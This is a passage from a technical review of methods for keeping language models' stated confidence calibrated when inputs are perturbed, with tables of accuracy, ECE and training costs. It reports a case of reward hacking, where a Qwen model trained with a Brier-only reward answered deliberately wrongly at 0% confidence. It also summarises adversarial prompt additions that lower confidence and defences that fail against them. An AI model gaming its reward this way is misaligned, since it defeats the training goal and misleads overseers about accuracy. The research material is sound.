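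The fine-tuned models were also told to paraphrase the question before answering, while the original models had an ordinary prompt. In NOVA, the method for noisy passages, instructions alone produced about half of the improvement, so this comparison needs a control in which the original models receive the paraphrasing prompt.

XParaCon also has the same weakness as agreement, because a model that gets every wording wrong has no variation in accuracy and therefore an infinite score. Before training, Mistral's maths accuracy varied less across wordings than Llama's, although it was less than half as high. The study does not show whether a model that checks its answer against a paraphrase also states better-calibrated confidence.

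### Neighbouring facts and misleading context

A model can answer a question correctly in every sample and still get it wrong when misleading context is added. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters answered correctly in all 30 samples. Agreement among samples, a common measure of confidence, was therefore 100% for every question. When they added misleading context, such as other speakers agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%.

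They propose judging how firmly a model knows a fact by testing related facts as well. Their score, Neighbor-Consistency Belief, is

score = s_0 × (s_1 × s_2 × … × s_m)^(1/m)

where s_0 is the share of samples that answer the main question correctly and s_1 to s_m are the shares for m related questions. If a model always knows who wrote *Frankenstein*, but gets two related questions right in 90% and 40% of samples, its score is 1 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. The dataset has 2,000 facts with about eight related questions each.

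The score helped predict which answers would stay correct. Among questions the models had answered correctly every time, Xu and colleagues compared the 35% with the highest scores and the 35% with the lowest. When other speakers gave misleading information, accuracy fell by 16.0% in the high group and 25.7% in the low group for Qwen2.5-32B, and by 18.7% and 28.3% for OLMo-2-32B. Asking the models to reconsider their answers usually reduced these losses. But the score can't be used as a confidence measure in a deployed system, because calculating it requires the correct answers to the main question and all the related ones.

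Their training method, Structure-Aware Training, does not use the score. It is a consistency loss with a frozen target:

1. Take 100 facts that the model does not know and fine-tune it on many paraphrases of each question and answer.
2. Freeze one copy of the trained model as the teacher.
3. Show a second copy the same questions after added text, which may be related to the fact or just background noise.
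4. Train the second copy to match the teacher's output on the question alone, by minimizing KL(teacher, student).

The table compares this method with its starting point and with training on supporting evidence for each fact. All figures are accuracy percentages for Qwen2.5-32B.

| Test | No training | Paraphrases | Supporting evidence | Structure-Aware Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New facts, no added context | 4.8 | 92.4 | 85.4 | 93.0 |
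| Misleading speakers | 8.2 | 20.1 | 31.0 | 58.1 |
| Misleading sources | 4.6 | 41.6 | 35.7 | 63.0 |
| Average of the two misleading tests | 6.4 | 30.9 | 33.4 | 60.6 |
| General exam questions (MMLU) | 72.8 | 82.9 | 81.1 | 80.1 |

Training on paraphrases alone taught the model the facts but gave little protection against misleading context, so a developer can't assume that a model that is steady across wordings will stay steady when passages are added. Structure-Aware Training nearly doubled accuracy on the misleading tests, though the experiment used only 100 facts.

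Xu and colleagues report no calibration error. The student learns to copy the teacher's confidence, and fine-tuning had probably made the teacher highly confident in the new facts. If the student kept, say, 90% confidence on the misleading tests, it would be about 30 points overconfident. Xu and colleagues also warn that someone could use the method to make a model retain false information despite contrary evidence. NOVA's rule for conflicting passages carries a similar risk.

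### Rewarding accurate verbal confidence

None of these methods compares confidence with correctness, but reinforcement learning can do so directly. The model writes a reply, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Because the scores depend on the model's current answers, the confidence targets can't go out of date.

The usual score for a question with a known answer is 1 if the reply is right and 0 if it is wrong, which gives the model no reason to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier score:

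reward = r − (q − r)²

where q is the stated confidence, and r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90% earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81, and a wrong one at 10% earns −0.01. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its average reward is

p² − (q − p)²

This is highest when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The p² term then rewards choosing the answer most likely to be right.

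*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward by considering users who accept an answer only above some confidence threshold t. An accepted answer scores 2(1 − t) if it is right and −2t if it is wrong. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives that reward, 2qr − q².

The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier score. With the Brier score alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model doing this. On questions of medium difficulty, its accuracy was zero and its ECE was 0.005. With the correctness term included, accuracy was 63% and ECE was 0.042.

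Replacing the Brier score with log loss causes a similar problem. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated at 50% confidence, gets an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model can get a higher reward, 0, by giving a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with eight paragraphs, most or all of them irrelevant, and two thirds of the questions lacked at least one paragraph needed to answer them. They then tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets.

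| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: ECE | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: AUROC | Other datasets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

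The Brier term nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. This result covers only the kind of distracting paragraphs the model had trained on. The other six datasets test new subjects and tasks rather than perturbed inputs, and an ECE of 0.21 on them is still large.

Later papers adjust the reward or the reply format. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) points out that right and wrong answers get the same reward when the model states 0% confidence, which may make training unstable. Its alternative reward is at least 1 for every right answer and at most 0 for every wrong one. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that training worked better when the model stated its confidence as a decimal, such as 0.8, than as a whole number. *RL-ARC* (2026) also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning.

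### Using the reward across wordings

No published study appears to have applied a Brier reward across several wordings of each question. The closest work is by Damani and colleagues, who found that training made confidence vary less between lines of reasoning that led to the same answer, but those lines of reasoning all began from the same prompt.

*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) also provides indirect evidence. It trained 12 models on a single prompt template and tested them on four. The trained models varied less across the templates than the original ones. However, "calibration" in that study means drawing random samples that match a distribution described in the prompt, which is a different skill from judging one's own answers.

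To extend the reward to several wordings, the developer would simply add the checked paraphrases to the training questions and score each reply as usual. The five replies about *Frankenstein* earn an average reward of 0.363. The average would fall to 0.360 if the model kept the same answers but stated 60% confidence every time, and rise to 0.96 if it answered "Mary Shelley" to all five wordings with 80% confidence. The reward therefore mainly trains the model to correct its wrong answers, which is also the best way to make steady confidence accurate.

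Adding a penalty for differences in confidence across wordings may be unnecessary, and it could do harm when some wordings are harder for the model. To test this, a developer could train one model on a single wording per question, another on five, and a third on five with the penalty, using the same number of replies for each. The test wordings should come from people or models that did not write the training paraphrases.

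### Defences that leave the model unchanged

Changing the prompt before the model answers would take less compute than training, but it has not worked well. Obadinma and Zhu tested four inference-time defences on Llama-3-8B against attacks that add natural-sounding text to the prompt to lower verbal confidence.

Two of the defences alter the prompt, one by paraphrasing it and the other, SmoothLLM, by making random changes to it. Neither did much to reduce the effect of the attacks, and both changed the stated confidence on unattacked prompts. Paraphrasing did so on 34% to 92% of these prompts and SmoothLLM on 72% to 100%, depending on the dataset and the way of asking for confidence. In one setting, paraphrasing raised average confidence by 24.8 points. Both defences depend on the model keeping its confidence steady when a prompt is harmlessly reworded, which it had not learned to do.

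The other two defences try to block suspicious prompts. A perplexity filter looks for text to which a language model assigns low probability, and LLM-Guard screens prompts for unsafe content. In most cases, both let through the majority of the prompts on which the attack had lowered the model's confidence. A perplexity filter has little to detect when the added text reads naturally.

Obadinma and Zhu also removed words from questions one at a time, in order of importance. The models' answers changed more and more often, but average confidence stayed within 15% of its original level even when most of the question was gone. Training that rewards only steady confidence would reinforce this behavior. Training therefore needs to combine paraphrase groups with questions that have lost essential words, using confidence targets for those questions that fall as accuracy does.

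## What the training costs on clean inputs

Training for calibrated confidence under perturbation can make a model underconfident and less accurate on clean inputs. Most of the methods also take more compute than ordinary training.

### Making a fair comparison

A fair test trains an ordinary model and one using the new method from the same starting weights, on the same examples, with the same random seeds and number of updates. *Confident in a Confidence Score* found significant differences in calibration between three seeds, even after the same number of passes through the data, so a single pair of training runs is weak evidence. It also found that the number of passes could change which method of computing confidence was best calibrated.

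The developer then fits a temperature to each model on the same clean validation examples and compares accuracy, average confidence, ECE and AUROC. Comparing accuracy alone can miss severe underconfidence. For example, Raina and colleagues used a temperature to lower DeBERTa's confidence to almost exactly 50% without changing any of its answers.

ECE can mislead in the other direction, because a method that only lowers confidence may appear to fix an overconfident model. The new method is worth using only if it keeps an advantage after the developer scales both models.

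AUROC and the risk-coverage curve help because they depend on the order of the confidences. The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among accepted answers (the risk) against the share of answers accepted (the coverage), with the most confident answers accepted first. Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 clean questions correctly and have an ECE near zero. The first model makes 14 mistakes (2%) among its 700 most confident answers, and the second makes 35 (5%). The second model's training has made its confidence less useful, although accuracy and ECE do not show it.

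### Accuracy before and after

The table gives accuracy on clean inputs in percent. A change counts as larger than the spread if it exceeds the sum of the two models' standard deviations across training runs.

| Method | Model and dataset | Before | After | Change | Larger than the spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | BERT, SWAG | 79.40 | 74.91 | −4.49 | Yes |
| Input mixup | BERT, SWAG | 79.40 | 74.98 | −4.42 | Yes |
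| Last-layer mixup | BERT, SWAG | 79.40 | 76.96 | −2.44 | Yes |
| Guided mixup | BERT, SWAG | 79.40 | 78.94 | −0.46 | No |
| Label smoothing | BERT, 20NG with 15 classes | 87.42 | 87.54 | +0.12 | Spread not given |
| On- and off-manifold samples | BERT, 20NG with 15 classes | 87.42 | 87.44 | +0.02 | Spread not given |
| Added DeepWordBug misspellings | DeBERTa, Rotten Tomatoes | 88.96 | 87.12 | −1.84 | Yes |
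| ASCC | DeBERTa, Rotten Tomatoes | 88.96 | 87.77 | −1.19 | Yes |
| PGD | DeBERTa, Rotten Tomatoes | 88.96 | 88.24 | −0.72 | No |
| FreeLB | DeBERTa, Rotten Tomatoes | 88.96 | 88.74 | −0.22 | No |
| ASCC with a heavily weighted consistency loss | BERT, IMDB | 93.1 | 74.6 | −18.5 | Spread not given |
| Consistency loss with labels | MedGemma-4B, medical questions | 84.2 | 82.3 | −1.9 | Spread not given |
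| Brier reward added to correctness reward | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0 | 62.1 | −0.9 | Spread not given |
| NOVA | Llama-3.1-8B, four question sets | – | – | About −5 | Spread not given |
| NOVA | Qwen2.5-7B, four question sets | – | – | +1.20 | Spread not given |
| NOVA | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, four question sets | – | – | +1.15 | Spread not given |
| NOVA | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, four question sets | – | – | +1.67 | Spread not given |

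The SWAG figures come from Park and Caragea, who did not train a control with the same code and seeds as their mixup models. Results for input mixup also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

The effect of label smoothing on accuracy differs greatly between studies. In Desai and Durrett's runs, it lowered BERT's accuracy by 2.8 to 4.5 points on the three training domains. Across the six datasets of Kong and colleagues, the change ranged from a loss of 0.35 points to a gain of 0.47. Kong and colleagues trained for up to 5 or 10 passes through the data, compared with Desai and Durrett's 3, which may have given the smoothed models enough time to match the unsmoothed ones.

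Training on on- and off-manifold samples together barely changed accuracy, but each type had a larger effect on its own. On-manifold samples alone raised accuracy to as much as 88.73%, while off-manifold samples alone lowered it to 86.48%. This is another reason to start with on-manifold samples alone.

The three gains that Liu and colleagues report for NOVA may be noise. Their test sets had at most 800 questions each, so average accuracy has a sampling error of roughly one point. The 5-point loss for Llama is less likely to be noise.

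### Augmented data against perturbed embeddings

Altinisik and colleagues tested in 2022 whether the cost in accuracy depends on how the perturbations are made. Besides an ordinary BERT model, they trained seven others on film reviews, using three approaches:

- Augmentation adds altered reviews before training starts. Back-translation translates each review into another language and back, while SSMBA hides some words and has a language model fill them in.
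- Input-space training attacks the model during training by swapping words. The three attacks were A2T, A2T-MLM and BERT-Attack.
- Embedding-space training shifts the embeddings instead. One version was PGD and the other was LDS, a consistency loss that looks for the shift that changes the output most.

They trained on IMDB and on MR, which Raina and colleagues call Rotten Tomatoes. The table shows clean accuracy, the average success rate of four word-swapping attacks (lower is better), and training time on IMDB.

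| Training | Accuracy, IMDB | Accuracy, MR | Attack success, IMDB | Attack success, MR | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.49% | 85.27% | 63.8% | 62.0% | 79 |
| SSMBA | 93.49% | 85.24% | 61.0% | 60.3% | 113 |
| Back-translation | 93.44% | 84.96% | 41.6% | 56.5% | 211 |
| A2T | 92.59% | 83.58% | 59.5% | 56.1% | 1,601 |
| A2T-MLM | 92.70% | 83.90% | 49.2% | 57.2% | 1,494 |
| BERT-Attack | 92.63% | 84.61% | 52.6% | 56.1% | 1,495 |
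| LDS | 93.24% | 86.49% | 71.4% | 61.5% | 163 |
| PGD | 93.80% | 86.59% | 66.2% | 60.5% | 158 |

Altinisik and colleagues conclude that input-space training gives the best protection and embedding-space training the best accuracy, but back-translation seems to offer a better trade-off. It gave the most protection on IMDB, came within half a point of the best on MR, and lost at most 0.3 points of accuracy. It also took about a seventh as long as the input-space methods.

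All three input-space methods lowered accuracy. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that some word swaps changed a review's meaning while the training set kept the old label. Back-translation and SSMBA take the whole review into account, so they are less likely to change its meaning.

PGD raised accuracy on both datasets, which Altinisik and colleagues say had not been reported before for language models. However, they don't report how much the results varied between seeds, and Raina and colleagues found that PGD slightly lowered DeBERTa's accuracy on the same MR reviews. PGD also made BERT easier to attack on IMDB, where TextFooler's success rate rose from 80.6% to 94.7%.

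The accuracy gains did not always extend to another domain. For models trained on MR and tested on Yelp reviews, PGD raised accuracy from 87.06% to 88.16%, but LDS lowered it to 81.80%.

To explain the better accuracy, Altinisik and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to one part of speech in models they had trained to label words. For adjectives, 6 of the 10 words that most activated the PGD model's selected neurons were adjectives, compared with 2 of 15 for ordinary BERT. For past-tense verbs, the counts were 0 of 5 for PGD and 5 of 5 for BERT. These results weakly support their view that embedding-space training produces more specialized neurons. They did not measure calibration.

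### Larger models and unrelated skills

A large language model can keep its accuracy on the task it was trained on but get worse at others. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* checked for this in 12 models, using samples of 100 questions from standard tests. After fine-tuning, average scores rose on MMLU, HellaSwag and WinoGrande and barely changed on TruthfulQA, but fell on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. Overall scores fell for many of the smaller models and for both Llama models. The fine-tuning taught models to sample from a stated distribution, and teaching them to judge their own answers might affect other skills differently.

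Noisy training data can also improve clean accuracy. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025), Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters scored highest on MMLU with unaltered instructions (66.0% and 78.6%) when all their training instructions had been perturbed. On GSM8K, the smaller models did better with less noise, so arithmetic is worth including in any check for lost skills.

Fine-tuning can also make a model's confidence less accurate on unrelated questions. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) asked models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on TruthfulQA, before and after training them on another task. Their Brier scores generally got worse, especially with standard fine-tuning. The paper's own method, FINCH, limited the increase in Brier score to 9.1 points. Some other methods kept the increase smaller, but models trained with them learned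 the new task much less well.

### Underconfidence

With two labels, label smoothing of 0.1 trains a model towards 95% confidence even on completely clear cases. A hospital that accepts the model's triage decisions only when its confidence is above 95% might then send nearly every case to a nurse.

In Desai and Durrett's results, fitting a temperature raised the smoothed models' ECE on SNLI, QQP and SWAG, although it should have corrected their underconfidence. One possible cause is that the temperature was fitted with the smoothed loss, which favors underconfidence. Fitting it with ordinary NLL avoids that problem.

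Consistency losses can cause underconfidence by making outputs less sensitive to every change in the input. Altinisik and colleagues illustrate this with a one-number model, y = θx. If LDS penalizes the change in output when x moves by δ, the estimate becomes

θ = Σ x_i y_i / Σ (x_i² + δ²)

If the true θ is 0.5, the average of x² is 1, and δ is 0.5, the estimate is 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4, so every prediction shrinks by a fifth. In a classifier, smaller logits mean lower confidence on both clean and perturbed inputs.

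Mixing training labels carries a similar risk. In Kong and colleagues' method, ECE began to rise when more than 20% of an on-manifold sample's label came from the other example used to create it.

### Compute

The next table shows how many times each method runs a training example, or an altered version of it, forward and backward through the network in one pass over the data. The counts follow from each method's steps.

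| Method | Runs per example | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, focal loss, entropy penalty | 1 | None |
| Input or last-layer mixup | 1 | None |
| Guided mixup | 1 | A full training run beforehand |
| One noisy copy, with or without a consistency loss | 2 | Making and checking the copies |
| On- and off-manifold samples | 5 | None |
| PGD with three search steps | 5 | None |
| NOVA | 1 | About 49 sampled replies per example kept |

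Actual training times depend on the software and hardware. Altinisik and colleagues used three search steps, but their PGD training took only about twice as long as ordinary training, compared with the 4 to 10 times that Wang and Lin measured. Park and Caragea did all their fine-tuning in less than 24 hours on one graphics card, while Dong and colleagues needed about 40 hours on a more powerful card to train a single model on SNLI.

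Label smoothing takes little extra computation but can use a lot of memory in a large language model. A batch of 8,000 tokens with a vocabulary of 128,000 produces about a billion logits, which take up 4 gigabytes at 4 bytes each. Efficient software avoids storing them all at once, but Huang and colleagues found that this software often doesn't support label smoothing, so they wrote a version that does.

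Writing the examples takes most of the resources used in NOVA's training. The sampled replies averaged 370 tokens, for a total of about 36 million tokens per model. NOVA also uses more compute after training, because the model writes out its reasoning about the passages every time it answers a question.

### Is the loss of accuracy necessary?

Altinisik and colleagues cite Tsipras and colleagues (2019) for the view that robustness and clean accuracy conflict, because some evidence helps on clean inputs but is easy for an attacker to alter. Suppose half of all reviews say "film" and half say "movie", that 70% of the first group and 40% of the second are positive, and that a model has no other evidence. The model gets 65% right if it predicts "positive" for "film" and "negative" for "movie", but an attacker who can swap the words can make every prediction wrong. A model that always predicts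 "positive" gets 55% right with or without the attack, and no model can have both this protection and the higher clean accuracy.

The conflict is smaller when the rest of the review gives the model better evidence. It also largely disappears for random typos, because they don't depend on the label. A model with enough data and capacity could learn the right probability for clean and misspelled text separately. The conflict remains only when a typo makes one input look like another, as when "form" becomes "from".

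Dong and colleagues' results suggest that part of the drop in clean accuracy seen in practice is avoidable. Increasing the weight on their consistency loss made BERT harder to attack but less accurate on clean reviews. The model's parameters also moved further from their pretrained values, which suggests that the model was losing useful knowledge of language. Their method, RIFT, rewards the model for keeping features that match those of the original pretrained network. For RoBERTa on IMDB, switching from the earlier training to RIFT raised clean accuracy from 80.1% to 84.2% and accuracy under the PWWS attack from 63.3% to 66.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning was still more accurate on clean reviews, at 94.9%.

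The evidence for BERT is less clear because its clean accuracy without RIFT is 74.6% in one table and 78.1% in another. With RIFT, it was 78.3%. Dong and colleagues chose their settings for the best accuracy under attack, so a developer who also gave some weight to clean accuracy would probably lose less of it.

PGD made BERT more accurate on IMDB but also easier to attack, so higher clean accuracy alone does not disprove the trade-off. Kong and colleagues' on-manifold samples are a better counterexample for calibration, because they raised accuracy by 1.3 points and cut ECE from 9.24% to 2.77%. But that result is for clean text, and the training set had only about 7,000 examples, so artificial data had more room to help.

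Whether a loss is acceptable depends on how many inputs are perturbed. If training lowers accuracy by a points on clean inputs and raises it by b points on perturbed ones, overall accuracy rises when the perturbed share is above a / (a + b). In the tests by Raina and colleagues, training with DeepWordBug misspellings lowered accuracy by 1.84 points on clean reviews and raised it by 17.3 points under the same attack, so overall accuracy rises if more than about 10% of reviews contain such misspellings. Under TextFooler's synonym swaps, the gain was only 4.5 points, so the share would have to exceed 29%.

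## Testing on unseen perturbations and on the worst case

A model trained on keyboard typos may stay calibrated on new keyboard typos but still become overconfident when a user pastes in an irrelevant paragraph. Users will send kinds of input the developer did not plan for, so a fair test needs held-out perturbation families, which the developer never uses for training or tuning.

### Reserving whole families

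Image research shows that testing a model only on the perturbation it was trained on can be misleading. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained image networks against one attack at a time and tested them on others. The table covers networks trained against an attack that may change every pixel by up to a set limit. A score of 100 means that a network is as accurate under an attack as the best network trained against that attack. The last column gives the average score on six attacks left out of training, including simulated fog and snow.

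| Limit in training | Clean accuracy | Score, trained attack | Average score, six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Raising the limit from 4 to 16 made the network much better against the attack used in training and worse against the others. A developer who tested only on the training attack would have chosen the wrong network. These results measure accuracy, but confidence training could overfit in the same way.

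*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also warns against training on the corruptions used to test general robustness. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) offers some theory on when protection should carry over to unseen attacks. It derives an upper bound on the loss under such an attack, and the bound depends on how much the model's internal features vary under the attacks used in training.

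For confidence in text models, the test has five steps:

1. Sort the perturbations into families by how they change the text. Keyboard typos and random letter swaps belong in one family, and so do paraphrases written by two different language models.
2. Leave out each family in turn. With four families, train four models on three families each, and test each model on the family it did not see.
3. Choose the settings, the stopping point and the temperature using only clean validation text and the three training families. Then freeze them.
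4. Train an ordinary model on clean text, give it its own frozen temperature, and run it through the same tests.
5. Report accuracy, average confidence and ECE for every family at every severity, followed by the average over families and the worst family.

If a developer changes the method after seeing a poor result on a held-out family of perturbations, they have started tuning on that family, so it helps to keep one more family for a single test at the end. The pretraining data of large language models also contains many typos and paraphrases, so a held-out family is unseen only during confidence training.

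### Reporting every family

Suppose a model trained on typos has an ECE of 0.06 on new typos, 0.09 on synonym swaps, 0.08 on paraphrases and 0.21 on distractors (irrelevant passages). The average is 0.11, which looks tolerable even though the model is poorly calibrated on distractors. If the model answers questions with the help of a search system, nearly every input may contain a distractor, and 0.21 is then the relevant figure. Including typos, the family used in training, also lowers the average, which is 0.13 over the three unseen families.

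Comparison with the ordinary model shows whether training on typos caused the failure. If the ordinary model's ECE on distractors is 0.12, the training made calibration worse, but if it is 0.30, the training helped, though not enough.

Models can also fail at different severities in different perturbation families. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) expands 100 school maths problems into 4,473 tests from seven families, most with five levels of severity. For each family, it reports a model's collapse point, the lowest severity at which the model's accuracy drops below 80% of its accuracy on the original problems. GPT-4o-mini collapsed on families that added context, which Gemini 2.5 Flash handled well. All four models tested collapsed when the prompt contained conflicting instructions.

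Golsefid measured accuracy, not calibration, but a collapse point could also be defined for confidence, as the lowest severity at which overconfidence is more than, say, 5 points higher than on clean text. Golsefid also classified most tests by how much the text had actually changed, because a language model asked for a level-3 perturbation may produce a level-2 one.

### The worst of several variants

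An average over inputs can hide failures too. A question may have nine harmless paraphrases and a tenth that produces a confident mistake. To look for such cases, one can make k variants of each question and keep the most overconfident:

worst-variant overconfidence = average over questions of max_j (c_j − y_j)

Here c_j is the model's confidence on variant j, and y_j is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

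The overconfidence measured on the worst of k variants grows with k even for a calibrated model. Suppose a model always reports 80% confidence and has an 80% chance of being right on each variant, independently of the others. It gets the worst variant right only if it gets all k right, which has probability 0.8^k, so the measured overconfidence is 0.8 − 0.8^k.

| Variants per question (k) | Accuracy on the worst variant | Apparent overconfidence |
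|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0 points |
| 2 | 64% | 16 points |
| 5 | 33% | 47 points |
| 10 | 11% | 69 points |

At the other extreme, if the model gets all variants of a question right or all of them wrong, the apparent overconfidence is zero for any k. Real models fall between these extremes, so a worst-variant score means little without a comparison. The developer should fix k in advance and report the same score for the ordinary model on the same variants. Attacks raise the same issue, because an attack that tries 500 edits per review searches a much larger set than one that tries 50.

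The search should target overconfidence, not just a large change in confidence. Obadinma and Zhu found that attacks on verbal confidence sometimes appeared to reduce the ECE of Llama models, probably because the models were already overconfident and lowering their confidence brought it closer to their accuracy.

Scores that measure how steady confidence is can also miss a bad variant. Xia and colleagues define a confidence method as robust if its confidence differs by no more than a small ε between any two equivalent prompts, which is a worst-case requirement. However, their score averages standard deviations. If nine prompts give 90% confidence and a tenth gives 40%, the largest difference is 50 points but the standard deviation is only 15. If confidence never changes on 99 other questions, this question lowers the overall score from 1 to only 0.9985. Reporting the largest difference for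 each question would reveal the 50-point gap.

### Sampling error in ECE

Small test sets make all these comparisons unreliable. With n examples and accuracy a, the standard error of accuracy is

√(a(1 − a) / n)

The standard error of an accuracy of 80% measured on 300 examples is 2.3 points. Two samples of that size could easily give 78% and 82% for the same model, so a 3-point gap between confidence and accuracy may be due to chance.

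Another problem with ECE is that it takes the absolute gap in each bin, so chance errors add up instead of cancelling. If a perfectly calibrated model's confidence is always close to 80% and its n answers are spread evenly over B bins, its expected ECE is about 0.8 × √(0.16 × B / n).

| Test examples | 5 bins | 10 bins | 15 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
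| 3,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With 300 examples and 10 bins, the ECE of 0.06 on typos in the earlier example would not be evidence of miscalibration, but the 0.21 on distractors clearly would be. Every family should have the same number of examples and bins, or the family with the fewest examples may have the highest ECE by chance. Taking the maximum of several noisy ECE values also overstates the worst-case ECE, so the worst family is worth measuring again on fresh examples.

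In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated models whose true calibration error they knew and found that this bias was most severe for perfectly calibrated models. A small test set therefore understates the success of training more when the training works better.

ECE also varies widely between samples. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) repeatedly drew subsets from 771 examples and computed ECE on each. The average ECE was 0.263 with a standard deviation of 0.038 for subsets of 50, and 0.240 with a standard deviation of 0.008 for subsets of 500. The 0.008 is too low because subsets of 500 out of 771 share most of their examples, and about 0.012 is more realistic. In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), one condition with about 40 to 50 valid answers per run had an ECE of 0.050 with a standard deviation of 0.049 across three seeds.

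### Bins and confidence intervals

Binning can raise or lower the measured ECE. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) attributes part of the error to grouping different confidences together and part to limited data. Using fewer bins lets more overconfidence and underconfidence cancel, but adding bins leaves fewer answers in each.

Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of answers gave less bias than bins of equal width. They proposed choosing the number of bins automatically, by adding bins as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. They then used ECE to choose among three recalibration methods for each of ten image networks. With the automatic number of bins, they chose the best method for seven networks, compared with three when they used the usual 15 equal-width bins.

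Verbal confidence needs different binning because models state few distinct numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on MMLU, where most of its stated confidences were values such as 90, 95 and 100. Changing from 10 to 20 bins altered ECE by up to about 13% of its value because some answers fell into different bins. A simple remedy is to give each common value its own bin and group the rare values together.

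A reported ECE needs a confidence interval, whichever binning is used. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws a thousand or more samples from the test questions with replacement, each the same size as the original set, and recomputes ECE on each one. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.097 on 1,000 questions, with a 95% interval from 0.075 to 0.126. The study could not confirm a difference of 0.006 between two of its models.

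To compare two methods, one should resample questions and keep both methods' answers to each question together, because both tend to fail on the same hard questions. All variants of a question should stay together too. Yu and colleagues went further and resampled groups of questions that shared a source. Even paired intervals can be wide. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) found a clear difference in ECE between two confidence measures in 11 of 15 comparisons, and the other four used a set of only 466 questions.

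*A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2024) showed that when ECE is small, bootstrap intervals contain the true value less often than they should. Resampling adds chance error to each bin a second time, which pushes the resampled ECEs upwards. The paper's alternative uses squared gaps between confidence and accuracy and subtracts the error expected from chance. If the resulting interval includes zero, the test cannot distinguish the model from a perfectly calibrated one.

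The Brier score and NLL don't use bins and can detect damage that ECE misses. In Yu and colleagues' French tests, both scores got worse at each level of editing for all six models, while ECE showed no steady trend. For Qwen3-14B, whose ECE barely changed, NLL rose from 0.571 to 0.579 and then 0.589.

### An audit of decision models

The most relevant recent test is Delaunay's audit of single-pass decision models, which examined five open models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Its perturbation tests covered three tasks. In e-SNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. HANS has the same task but includes sentence pairs designed to mislead. For example, "The clerk coughed" does not follow from "The judge behind the clerk coughed", although all its words appear there in the same order. In the third task, the model rates the urgency of invented emergency-room notes.

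Delaunay counts five perturbation families: typos in 5%, 10% or 20% of the longer content words, an added irrelevant sentence, and text in lower case without punctuation. The three typo settings differ only in severity, so there are three distinct families. The program that added the typos skipped words such as "not" and "never" to avoid reversing a sentence's meaning.

The table shows changes from clean text for the smallest model, Tev1-0.8B, on its multiple-choice questions. The ranges are 95% bootstrap intervals.

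| Perturbation | e-SNLI: accuracy | e-SNLI: answers changed | e-SNLI: ECE | HANS: accuracy | HANS: answers changed | HANS: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, 5% | −0.020 | 2% | +0.001 (−0.03 to 0.04) | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Typos, 10% | −0.067 | 9% | +0.008 (−0.03 to 0.06) | −0.027 | 12% | +0.060 (0.01 to 0.10) |
| Typos, 20% | −0.100 | 17% | +0.030 (−0.02 to 0.09) | −0.133 | 27% | +0.069 (−0.01 to 0.15) |
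| Irrelevant sentence | −0.020 | 10% | +0.008 (−0.03 to 0.06) | +0.020 | 5% | +0.020 (−0.04 to 0.05) |
| Lower case, no punctuation | −0.007 | 1% | +0.023 (−0.02 to 0.05) | −0.007 | 2% | −0.009 (−0.04 to 0.05) |

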